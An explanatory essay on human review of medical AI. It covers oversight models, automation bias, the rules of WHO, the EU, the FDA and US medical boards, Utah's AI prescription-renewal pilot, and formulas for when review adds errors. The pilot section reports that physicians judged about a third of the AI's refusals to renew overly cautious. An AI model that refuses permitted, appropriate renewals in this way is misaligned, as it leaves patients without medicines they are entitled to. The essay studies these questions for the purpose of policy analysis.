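# Human-in-the-loop health AI as a safety check and as a way to build local skill and ownership

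## What human in the loop means in health care, and who requires it

In health care, a human in the loop is a person who must review, approve or make each decision that an AI system contributes to. Most medical AI used in patient care now requires such a person. They may be a radiologist, a family doctor or another frontline worker, meaning anyone who delivers care directly, including nurses and community health workers.

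Suppose a patient asks a clinic through its website whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood pressure tablet. A large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating AI behind ChatGPT, drafts a reply. A doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary, and sends it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician in this position the "final filter", and describes a wider shift in clinical work from making decisions to reviewing decisions made by a machine. The doctor's job is to catch mistakes, such as a wrong dose, or a draft that is accurate about ibuprofen in general but leaves out this patient's failing kidneys. The doctor may also know things that aren't in the patient's record, and is accountable for the reply once it is sent.

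### Three models of oversight

Policy documents usually take their vocabulary from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a European Commission expert group published in 2019. The group defined human in the loop as a person being able to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which it considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Health care tends to use the term more strictly, to mean that a person has to act, not just that they can. For example, no reply to the ibuprofen question leaves the clinic until the doctor acts.

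With a human on the loop, the AI acts on individual cases while a person monitors it and can step in. A nurse would be on the loop if the clinic let the software answer routine questions by itself while the nurse watched the outgoing replies and could stop them.

Human in command means control over the system as a whole, including whether to use it and for what. A medical director who lets the software answer questions about appointments but not about drugs, and who can withdraw it, is in command even without reading any drafts. A doctor can approve every reply without being in command if they have no power to change the tool or refuse it.

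### Where the person stands in the workflow

Systems with a doctor in the loop differ in what the doctor sees and when. In the ibuprofen case, the AI writes a full draft, which the doctor then approves. Software that writes up a consultation from a recording works the same way. Correcting the text takes more effort than accepting it with one click. Omissions are also harder to spot than false statements, because nothing on the page marks where the missing fact should be.

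In the classic form of decision support, software advises a clinician about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. For example, a radiologist may open a chest X-ray on which AI software has already outlined a suspected tumour. The radiologist writes the report, but sees the AI's output before forming an opinion.

In other designs, the clinician decides first and the software checks the decision. The clinician examines the patient and records a diagnosis and a treatment without input from the software, which then compares them with the rest of the record and raises a warning if something looks wrong. The clinician then decides whether the warning justifies changing the plan.

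A system can also send people only the cases that the AI passes on. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Suppose the model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a precursor B-cell. Ordinary software reports "plasma cell" without showing the doubt. Gitau argues for models that give no answer below a set level of confidence and refer the cell to an expert. This reserves scarce expertise for the uncertain cases. However, no human is in the loop for the cases that the software settles alone, so an error made with high confidence never reaches the expert. Gitau warns that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

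Finally, a person can audit samples, for instance by reading fifty of the thousand replies that a clinic's software sent last month. The audit comes too late for those fifty patients, but it can uncover a pattern of mistakes, so that someone with authority can change the tool or stop it. A hospital can combine these positions, and a tool that refers its uncertain cases to a person also needs an audit of the cases it handles alone.

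### How review goes wrong

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines automation bias as the tendency of people to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. The bias produces errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice. For example, a pathologist might accept, without a second look, a software count that wrongly puts a patient's plasma cells below the 10% needed for a diagnosis of myeloma. It also produces errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no prompt came, as when a radiologist misses a tumour in a part of the scan that the software left unmarked. AHRQ associates the bias with time pressure and heavy workloads. It also describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people watch a tool less closely because it is rarely wrong and so miss the few errors it makes.

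Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means disregarding correct machine advice. For example, an emergency doctor might dismiss a correct sepsis warning because the patient looks well, and antibiotics then start hours late.

Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without a check that could detect an error. A doctor who approves forty AI-drafted replies in five minutes without opening a single patient's record is rubber-stamping. The doctor may do this despite distrusting the software, because there is no time to check.

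Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because too many of them are unhelpful. For example, a prescriber who has seen thirty trivial drug interaction warnings in one shift might click past the next one, even though it is about a dangerous combination.

These failures can be hard to tell from good work. A doctor who approves 98% of drafts may be careless, or may have an excellent tool. Showing that review works requires figures such as the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. It also requires a count of false overrides, cases in which the reviewer replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error and be useless. In everyday practice nobody has a list of the wrong outputs, so researchers and auditors sometimes insert deliberate mistakes, called planted errors, to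 see whether reviewers notice them.

### What the World Health Organization asks for

The broadest statement comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), which in 2021 endorsed six ethical principles for AI in health. Under the first, the protection of human autonomy, people should keep control of medical decisions and of health systems as a whole, according to the text reproduced on the website ICTworks. The WHO wanted oversight to be meaningful and clinicians to be able to override a system. It addressed the principles to governments, developers, companies and civil society, but they are not binding. The UN's telecommunications agency later issued the same six in a document it labelled informative, with no mandatory provisions (ITU, 2022).

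WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) extends the advice to large multi-modal models, which can take in images and other data as well as text. It warns of automation bias in professionals and patients, which, according to CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, could lead them to overlook errors or delegate decisions improperly. The WHO also recommended that independent auditors check widely used models after release, but it has not set what share of errors the people reviewing a model's output should catch.

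### What the European Union requires

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires any company that makes a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

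Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's note *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this category covers AI products that already need an outside body's assessment under EU device law, as the great majority of diagnostic imaging and decision-support software does. Some simple devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the category.

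None of this applies to medical devices yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament said that standards and support measures needed to be in place first. A Commission proposal of December 2025 could also narrow the duties before they start. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device regulations the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

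The Act comes closer to requiring evidence than the WHO does. It requires oversight to be effective, and the manufacturer's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures. But Article 14 doesn't specify what share of wrong outputs reviewers must catch, and a manufacturer can write the assessment without ever showing a reviewer a wrong output.

### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

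In the United States, a clinician's ability to review software's recommendations can determine whether the government regulates the software. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement. The maker must also intend the clinician to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

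The FDA revised its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. The law firm Cooley's note *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm and what data they used, and that the software tell the clinician when patient information is missing. The guidance now discusses automation bias under this condition instead of the third, where it appeared in 2022. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its output. The agency will therefore not oversee software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary records, but it will oversee the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The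 FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list when only one option is clinically appropriate.

The exemption does not cover AI that outlines a tumour on an X-ray, because software that analyses images remains a device. For software that does qualify, the exemption depends on what the maker intends and what information the clinician receives, and very little on how clinicians then behave. According to the only sentence on clinicians' behaviour in the guidance, which is not binding, developers may in some cases need usability testing to see whether they have met the fourth condition.

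### What American medical boards expect of the physician

State medical boards license and discipline doctors but have no authority over software. Their federation, the FSMB, therefore holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and says the physician should be accountable for any harm that results (*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, 2024).

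Physicians who follow an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without their own reason may fall short of the standard of care, even if the patient does well. Physicians who depart from the recommendation should document why and be prepared to defend the choice if the outcome is bad. The FSMB accepts that some algorithms are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but it still expects physicians to give a reasonable interpretation of how the tool arrived at its output and to explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. Physicians must also review notes that AI writes for them, since inadequate records were already the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

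The federation says that hospitals and insurers, which choose the tools, should give physicians performance reports and regularly review how well each tool works, and that developers should build tools that boards can audit. The policy does not call for a similar review of how well physicians catch errors. In the commentary *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) doubts that physicians can still do what the policy expects of them.

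The policy assumes that a physician is present, but that assumption is being challenged. In May 2026 the federation set up a group to study AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Eleven organisations signed Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), which objects to a Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. Utah's AI office is going ahead with the pilot even though the state's medical licensing board has called for its suspension. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

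### Two purposes

In all of these rules, the person's main job is to catch errors and answer for the result. The rules mostly treat skill as something the reviewer should already have, although the FSMB lists declining skill among the dangers of over-reliance on AI.

A second reason for keeping people in the loop, besides checking the AI's errors, is to build skill and ownership among the people who use it. A nurse who works through cases with an AI tool might become a better nurse, and so avoid deskilling, which is the loss of a clinician's ability through reliance on a tool. A clinic whose staff help run the tool might also gain local ownership, meaning that the institutions and workers using it have the practical power to inspect, change, pay for, replace or stop it.

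## The arguments for and against keeping a person in the decision

### Information the model lacks

An AI system has only the patient information in its input. A clinician may also notice that a patient is breathless after climbing the stairs, or learn that the patient stopped taking a drug because it cost too much. If some of the AI's errors come from missing facts that the clinician has, a clinician who reviews the output can catch errors that better software would still make. According to the law article *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), regulators and hospitals do some of the work of making sure a tool is safe, but they leave much of it to the provider in the room, who "presumably knows the patient".

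That "presumably" is the weak point, because a doctor who approves AI-drafted replies without opening the records knows less about the patient than software that has searched them. Even a reviewer with extra facts can do net harm by overruling correct outputs more often than wrong ones. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, points out that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. The article acknowledges that such tasks, like board examinations, don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. An examination question also gives the doctor and the AI the same facts, which removes the advantage this argument relies on. The argument therefore seems strong for a nurse at the bedside but weak for a distant doctor who has only the same information as the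 software.

### Someone to answer for the result

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in Annals of Internal Medicine that the clinician should keep the decision however accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI already matches or exceeds doctors at some kinds of diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they say that choice has no single correct answer. For example, a guideline might recommend a blood thinner for an 85-year-old who falls often and fears bleeding more than a stroke. Withholding the drug may be good medicine, and Parsons and Rodman argue that someone must answer for departing from the guideline. They add that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system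 "with nothing to lose".

Whether accountability improves decisions is an empirical question, and it could make them worse. In an example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues in the BMJ, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the AI is right, harm to the patient and liability for a delayed diagnosis. A doctor worried about being sued therefore has a reason to order the biopsy, even if they believe the cyst is harmless.

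The example supports the broader argument in *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) that this form of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Such oversight assumes that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can care for patients while reliably detecting and correcting the errors of complex software. If they can't, they are still held responsible for the errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system.

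Experiments with mock jurors give the charge some support. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it, 72.9% did. That share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The participants were reading a short case, and real courts have barely faced the question. But a radiologist who knew of these results would have a reason to follow the AI's flag even when they disagreed with it.

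The best reply is that a legislature can move the blame without removing the person from the decision. Utah published draft legislation on 24 November 2026 that tries to do this. It would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care, as long as the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. If a system acts before any clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it, including the developer, would be open to a malpractice claim as a health care provider would be.

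A law like this would weaken the crumple-zone objection, but it would also weaken Parsons and Rodman's argument, since they say a clinician really owns a decision only when they have a stake in the outcome. That stake shrinks as the law shields the clinician more. To keep some of that stake, the draft lets a patient's lawyer show that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

### Review in name only

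Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made the most sweeping criticism in the Lancet in June 2026. According to the summary that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) shared in *Who's really in the loop?*, they call human-in-the-loop oversight more a "symbolic reassurance" than a real protection. They argue, among other things, that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce review to rubber-stamping.

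Even a reviewer with plenty of time may miss some harms. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, and that oversight built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. Suppose a tool slightly underestimates the risk of kidney disease in poor, elderly migrant women. Each estimate would look plausible even to a doctor who read it carefully, because the error shows up only across hundreds of patients, where an audit could find it.

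They therefore propose that clinicians treat the AI's output as one contribution to a discussion, that communities run governance bodies that can suspend a harmful system, and that liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Defenders of human review answer that the criticism applies to bad review. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen write in npj Digital Medicine that reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene (the comment is summarised in Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*). Utah's draft would turn a similar idea into law. According to Nonalgorithmic, review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the individual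 patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample would not count, nor would approval by someone too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each case properly.

Review of that quality takes time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI drafted reports for patients with chronic illnesses and doctors edited them. The pilot revealed what the paper calls an accountability paradox, in which professional responsibility requires the doctor to verify everything. Verifying everything reduces the time the software saves, and saving time is often why the hospital bought it. In a letter to Utah's AI office, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that institutions often pressure professionals to approve AI outputs quickly. The four conditions are sensible, but a hospital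 that meets them gives up some of the time savings it hoped for, so I expect many hospitals to fall short of them.

### Practice, and a say in the tool

The argument from skill also starts from a plausible premise, that clinical judgement fades without use. If the AI makes the decisions, clinicians stop using their judgement, and eventually nobody can tell when the AI is wrong or manage without it when it breaks down. Clinicians should therefore keep making the decisions. Public Citizen cites loss of skill among its reasons for opposing Utah's automated prescriptions.

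But reviewing an AI's finished answer, such as a diagnosis, exercises a different ability from working one out. So the argument supports arrangements in which clinicians form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. It gives much less support to the usual kind of review, in which they see the AI's answer first. If the clinician is less accurate than the AI, today's patients also face a higher risk of error so that the clinician can gain skills that benefit later patients. The medical profession accepts this tradeoff with trainees, but they work under a supervisor who can correct their mistakes.

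The argument from ownership is that workers should share in decisions about a tool because they know how it fails in their own setting, and because people who have had a say in a tool are more willing to use it, report its faults and defend it to colleagues. Utah is a small example of what happens when people with relevant knowledge are left out. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions with AI. In its April letter calling for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Its head, the family physician Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the state had essentially told the board it had no say.

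Before the launch, the state consulted some clinicians, who recommended taking several risky drugs off the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards found further problems once they could see the list, raising concerns about heart-rhythm drugs, blood thinners, steroids and diuretics. In response, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and having the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of three anti-clotting drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the board it looked forward to involving it more, and the two later set up a joint working group.

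This is decent evidence that outside clinicians can improve a tool, but it only weakly supports keeping them in the loop, because they improved it by changing the list of drugs and the questions the AI asks, not by approving patients' renewals. Making those changes is a form of command over the system.

### Where there is no clinician to review

All of these arguments assume that a clinician is available. In many places, health workers turn to AI because no specialist is there. In rural Nigeria, for example, the app Ubenwa has helped to detect birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around the time of birth, where no medical expert was present. A rule that a medical expert must approve every output would either be ignored in such places or keep the tool from the people who need it most. Abulibdeh and colleagues call oversight that relies on continuous human availability "structurally unrealistic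 and possibly risk-enhancing" in low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians see very large numbers of patients.

One proposed alternative would move the duty of oversight from the clinician to the state. It is based on the human right to science, which includes a right to benefit from scientific progress. On this view, governments should test and certify medical AI before anyone uses it, remove laws that unjustifiably block access, and provide legal remedies when a tool harms someone. The proposal gives access and safety equal weight, whereas risk-based rules put safety first.

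Certification can establish that a tool works on average, or in the settings where it was tested, but it can't detect a problem with a particular recording, such as a baby's cry recorded next to a diesel generator. A country that is short of doctors may also be short of people who can evaluate medical software. A place without a specialist usually still has a nurse, a midwife or a community health worker. The low-resource objection is strongest if the reviewer has to be a medical expert. If a less qualified person can catch a useful share of errors, the objection becomes an argument about who should review and what they should look for.

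### Removing the doctor from a bounded task

Utah has the best-documented case of a state planning to take the doctor out of a medical decision. The first argument for doing so is that the task is narrow, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose, and the AI decides only whether the patient should continue. Utah's AI office adds that the human check the AI would replace is often shallow. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give a patient an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed without asking the prescriber. Delay can also harm patients. The office cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines, and a figure showing that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If the AI is about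 as careful as the existing check and much faster, patients should benefit.

*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an AI service that renews prescriptions. The service costs $4. A patient picks from about 190 medicines and answers a few questions, and the AI also uses a record of the prescriptions the patient has filled. It can't issue new prescriptions or change a treatment, and the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. When the AI detects clinical uncertainty, it passes the request to a licensed physician.

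The pilot is designed to reduce physician review in stages. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes to the pharmacy, and they check the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works by itself and refers a request to a clinician only when its rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later stages differently, with checks on 10% of cases and then on random samples. After seven months, the pilot was still in the first stage.

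#### What the results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. The company has publicised a figure of 97% for the AI's agreement with human doctors, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. The second review could only raise the figure, because the second physician saw only cases that the first had held back. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians judged this to be right in 69% of them and overly cautious in 31%.

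About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the risk in cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, add that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

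These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the AI is safe without a doctor. The physicians worked for the company, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had developed kidney disease that appeared in neither the dispensing record nor the patient's answers, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The best argument for involving a clinician is that they can add information the AI lacks, and these reviewers had little to add. The pilot is also small. Nonalgorithmic cites data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, which would be too few to reveal a rare but serious harm.

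In its memorandum, the AI office acknowledges that a dispensing record may omit information such as recent laboratory results, a new pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. It also concedes that missing information generally matters most in chronic disease care, which is what the pilot is for. The office still chose not to require access to the full record, because that would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve the record or arrange a free video appointment, and ask for a reason if patients decline. The patient's own doctor may not learn of a renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert primary care providers, although it does send the data to the national dispensing record.

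Doctronic's terms of service are also relevant to the argument about blame. They said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and they capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state told patients that a doctor was overseeing the system, while the company disclaimed responsibility for the result. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The state's slides later listed changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

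#### Where the pilot stands

Utah is expanding the experiment. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the state approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, with an immediate handover to a clinician if the AI detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators and further pilots in October 2026, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk but warns of scope creep. In slides for the medical board, the state asked for help with about 40 more proposals.

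The November draft would limit this growth. Under the draft, checking a sample of renewals, or checking them after the patient has the drug, would not count as meaningful review, so Doctronic would be classed as an autonomous system in the later stages of its plan. Such systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits and no waiver of malpractice liability. The draft is for the 2027 legislative session and is still open to comment.

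Utah's process partly resembles the proposal to move oversight to the state. Before approving a product, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy consults clinical and technical reviewers and tries to make the software fail, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. But Utah also had physicians to review the early cases and investigators to monitor the company. A poorer country that copied the approval process without those people would take a greater risk.

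### When the two purposes need different people

Suppose a rural clinic uses AI to read chest X-rays, and the AI gets 100 out of every 1,000 wrong. A specialist in the capital, who reads the images without seeing the AI's answer, would catch 70 of those errors, and the clinic's nurse would catch 40. If the only aim is to catch errors, and both overrule correct AI readings equally rarely, the clinic should send the images to the specialist. But the nurse would learn little from that, and the clinic would depend on both a distant company and a distant doctor. Giving the job to the nurse would build skill at the clinic but leave 30 more wrong readings per 1,000 X-rays.

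The gap won't always be that wide, and the nurse can be the better checker. The nurse knows which patient had tuberculosis last year and which drug is out of stock, and may catch errors that the specialist can't see. But where the nurse is the weaker checker, calling the arrangement a safety measure hides the additional errors that get missed. The clinic should at least know how many errors it is accepting for the sake of training.

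The two purposes also imply different times to end review. Utah's plan withdraws the physicians as evidence builds up that they agree with the AI. That makes sense for a safety check, since a reviewer who changes almost nothing costs money and delays treatment, but high agreement is no reason to remove a reviewer who is there to learn. Utah's choice of reviewers is harder to defend for either purpose, because Doctronic's physicians are not independent of the company and are not the clinicians who will look after the patient next year.

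Ownership may also make workers reluctant to find fault with a tool they helped to build and defend to their colleagues. A hospital that wants an honest estimate of the tool's error rate would do better to ask someone with no stake in the answer.

A clinic could have a nurse read each X-ray first and commit to an answer, then have a specialist check the result before treatment starts and send back corrections. The nurse would get practice and feedback, and the patient would get the specialist's stronger check. But this takes two people's time for every image, and the clinic probably bought the AI because it couldn't afford a specialist.

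## When a second check reduces errors, worked out in numbers

The comparison between the specialist and the nurse assumed that both overrule correct readings at the same low rate. In practice, whether review reduces errors can depend on how often the reviewer overrules correct readings.

### The formula

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the false override rate, meaning the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. An error can survive because the AI is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which happens in *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. The reviewer can also introduce an error where the AI was right, which happens in (1 − *e*)*f* of cases. Adding these gives the error rate after review:

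final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore lowers it only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, that is, if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil.

Suppose an AI misreads 10% of chest X-rays, and a radiologist catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overrules 5% of its correct readings. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the AI misreads 100. The radiologist corrects 60 of those and misses 40, but also wrongly overrules 45 of the 900 correct readings. That leaves 85 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. The gain is small even though the radiologist catches most of the AI's errors, because the 45 new errors offset three-quarters of the 60 corrections.

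If an AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches 16% of its errors and spoils 1% of its correct answers makes the results worse. Out of 10,000 answers, the AI gets 200 wrong. The reviewer corrects 32 of them but spoils 98 of the 9,800 correct ones, which leaves 266 errors and raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.7%. The 16% catch rate is realistic for some reviewers. Ashoo reports an experiment in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the falsehoods in medical information written by the model GPT-4o. The other two figures are only illustrative.

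The table shows the results when each reviewer checks AI systems of different accuracy. The last column gives the break-even point, the ratio of *c* to *f* above which review helps.

| AI's error rate | After a reviewer with *c* = 60%, *f* = 5% | After a reviewer with *c* = 16%, *f* = 1% | Break-even ratio of *c* to *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 4 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 9 |
| 5% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 19 |
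| 2% | 5.7% | 2.7% | 49 |
| 1% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 99 |

The reviewer who catches 60% of errors adds more errors than they remove once the AI's error rate falls below about 7.7%. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, this reviewer nearly triples the error rate. The reviewer who catches only 16% does less damage in that case because they rarely overrule the AI.

Review can therefore become harmful as the AI improves, unless false overrides also fall. After a hospital upgrades its software, a check that used to reduce errors could start adding them, even though the reviewers work exactly as before. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 16% of its errors, review helps only if they wrongly override fewer than about one in 300 correct answers.

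Emanuel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an August 2026 JAMA essay. According to Medical Economics, they argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, having people correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. According to a synopsis by the medical reference service epocrates, they think AI alone will probably soon provide better care in five fundamental cognitive tasks in medicine.

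The broadest evidence comes from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, on average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. But they outperformed people without AI in 85% of the studies. A hospital that compares its doctors with and without AI could therefore see a real improvement and still get worse results than the AI would alone.

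A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still reduce errors by overruling it only when they are more likely to be right, for instance when they have a laboratory result that the AI lacked.

### Errors of different severity

The formula counts a fatal overdose and a needless follow-up call as one error each. In the example where review raises the error rate to 2.7%, the reviewer introduces about three errors for each one they correct. Review still reduces harm overall if a typical corrected error would have done more than three times as much harm as a typical new one.

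Ashoo points out that in the experiment with junior clinicians, detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose. This gives little support to the idea, which defenders of review might hold, that a dangerous dose usually attracts more attention than a clumsy sentence. A hospital that relies on reviewers to catch the worst errors should therefore count those errors separately.

### When the AI checks the clinician

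The same formula applies when the clinician decides and the AI checks the decision, as in the AI Consult system used by clinics in Nairobi. Here *e* is the clinician's error rate, *c* is the share of those errors that the clinician corrects because of the AI's warnings, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that the clinician changes for the worse after a warning.

Both *c* and *f* now depend on how often the AI flags a decision and how often the clinician acts on the flag. Suppose clinicians make the wrong decision in 15% of visits. The AI flags 80% of these errors and clinicians correct half of the flagged errors, so *c* is 40%. It also flags 10% of the correct decisions, and clinicians change a tenth of those to wrong ones, so *f* is 1%. The error rate falls from 15% to just under 10%. If alert fatigue sets in and clinicians act on only a tenth of the correct flags, *c* drops to 8%,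 even though the software is as accurate as before.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used this order with difficult written cases about kidney disease. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestions had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without AI. The suggestions rarely led anyone to abandon a correct answer, so *f* was close to zero, and the results imply that *c* was roughly a third. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians missed many possible corrections.

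This order makes it easier for a check to help wherever clinicians err more often than the AI, because *e* is higher. But helping here means only improving on the clinician working alone. The kidney specialists clearly did better with their tool than without it, yet they were still much less accurate than the AI alone.

### When both make the same mistake

How much a reviewer can catch depends on error overlap, the degree to which the clinician and the AI go wrong on the same cases. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each misread 10% of X-rays for a tumour. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1% of the X-rays. If the errors are correlated, the share is higher. For two readers with the same error rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their errors, it is

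share both get wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the AI and the radiologist are both wrong is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The radiologist would then also get 55% of the AI's errors wrong, so the highest possible catch rate falls from 90% to 45%.

Low overlap in errors helps only if someone can tell who is right when the two disagree. If the radiologist's reading always prevails, the final error rate is the radiologist's own 10%, whatever the overlap. Suppose instead that a third reader settles the disagreements and gets nine in ten of them right. With independent errors, the final error rate is 2.8%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 6.4%, because both are wrong together more often and the third reader never sees those cases.

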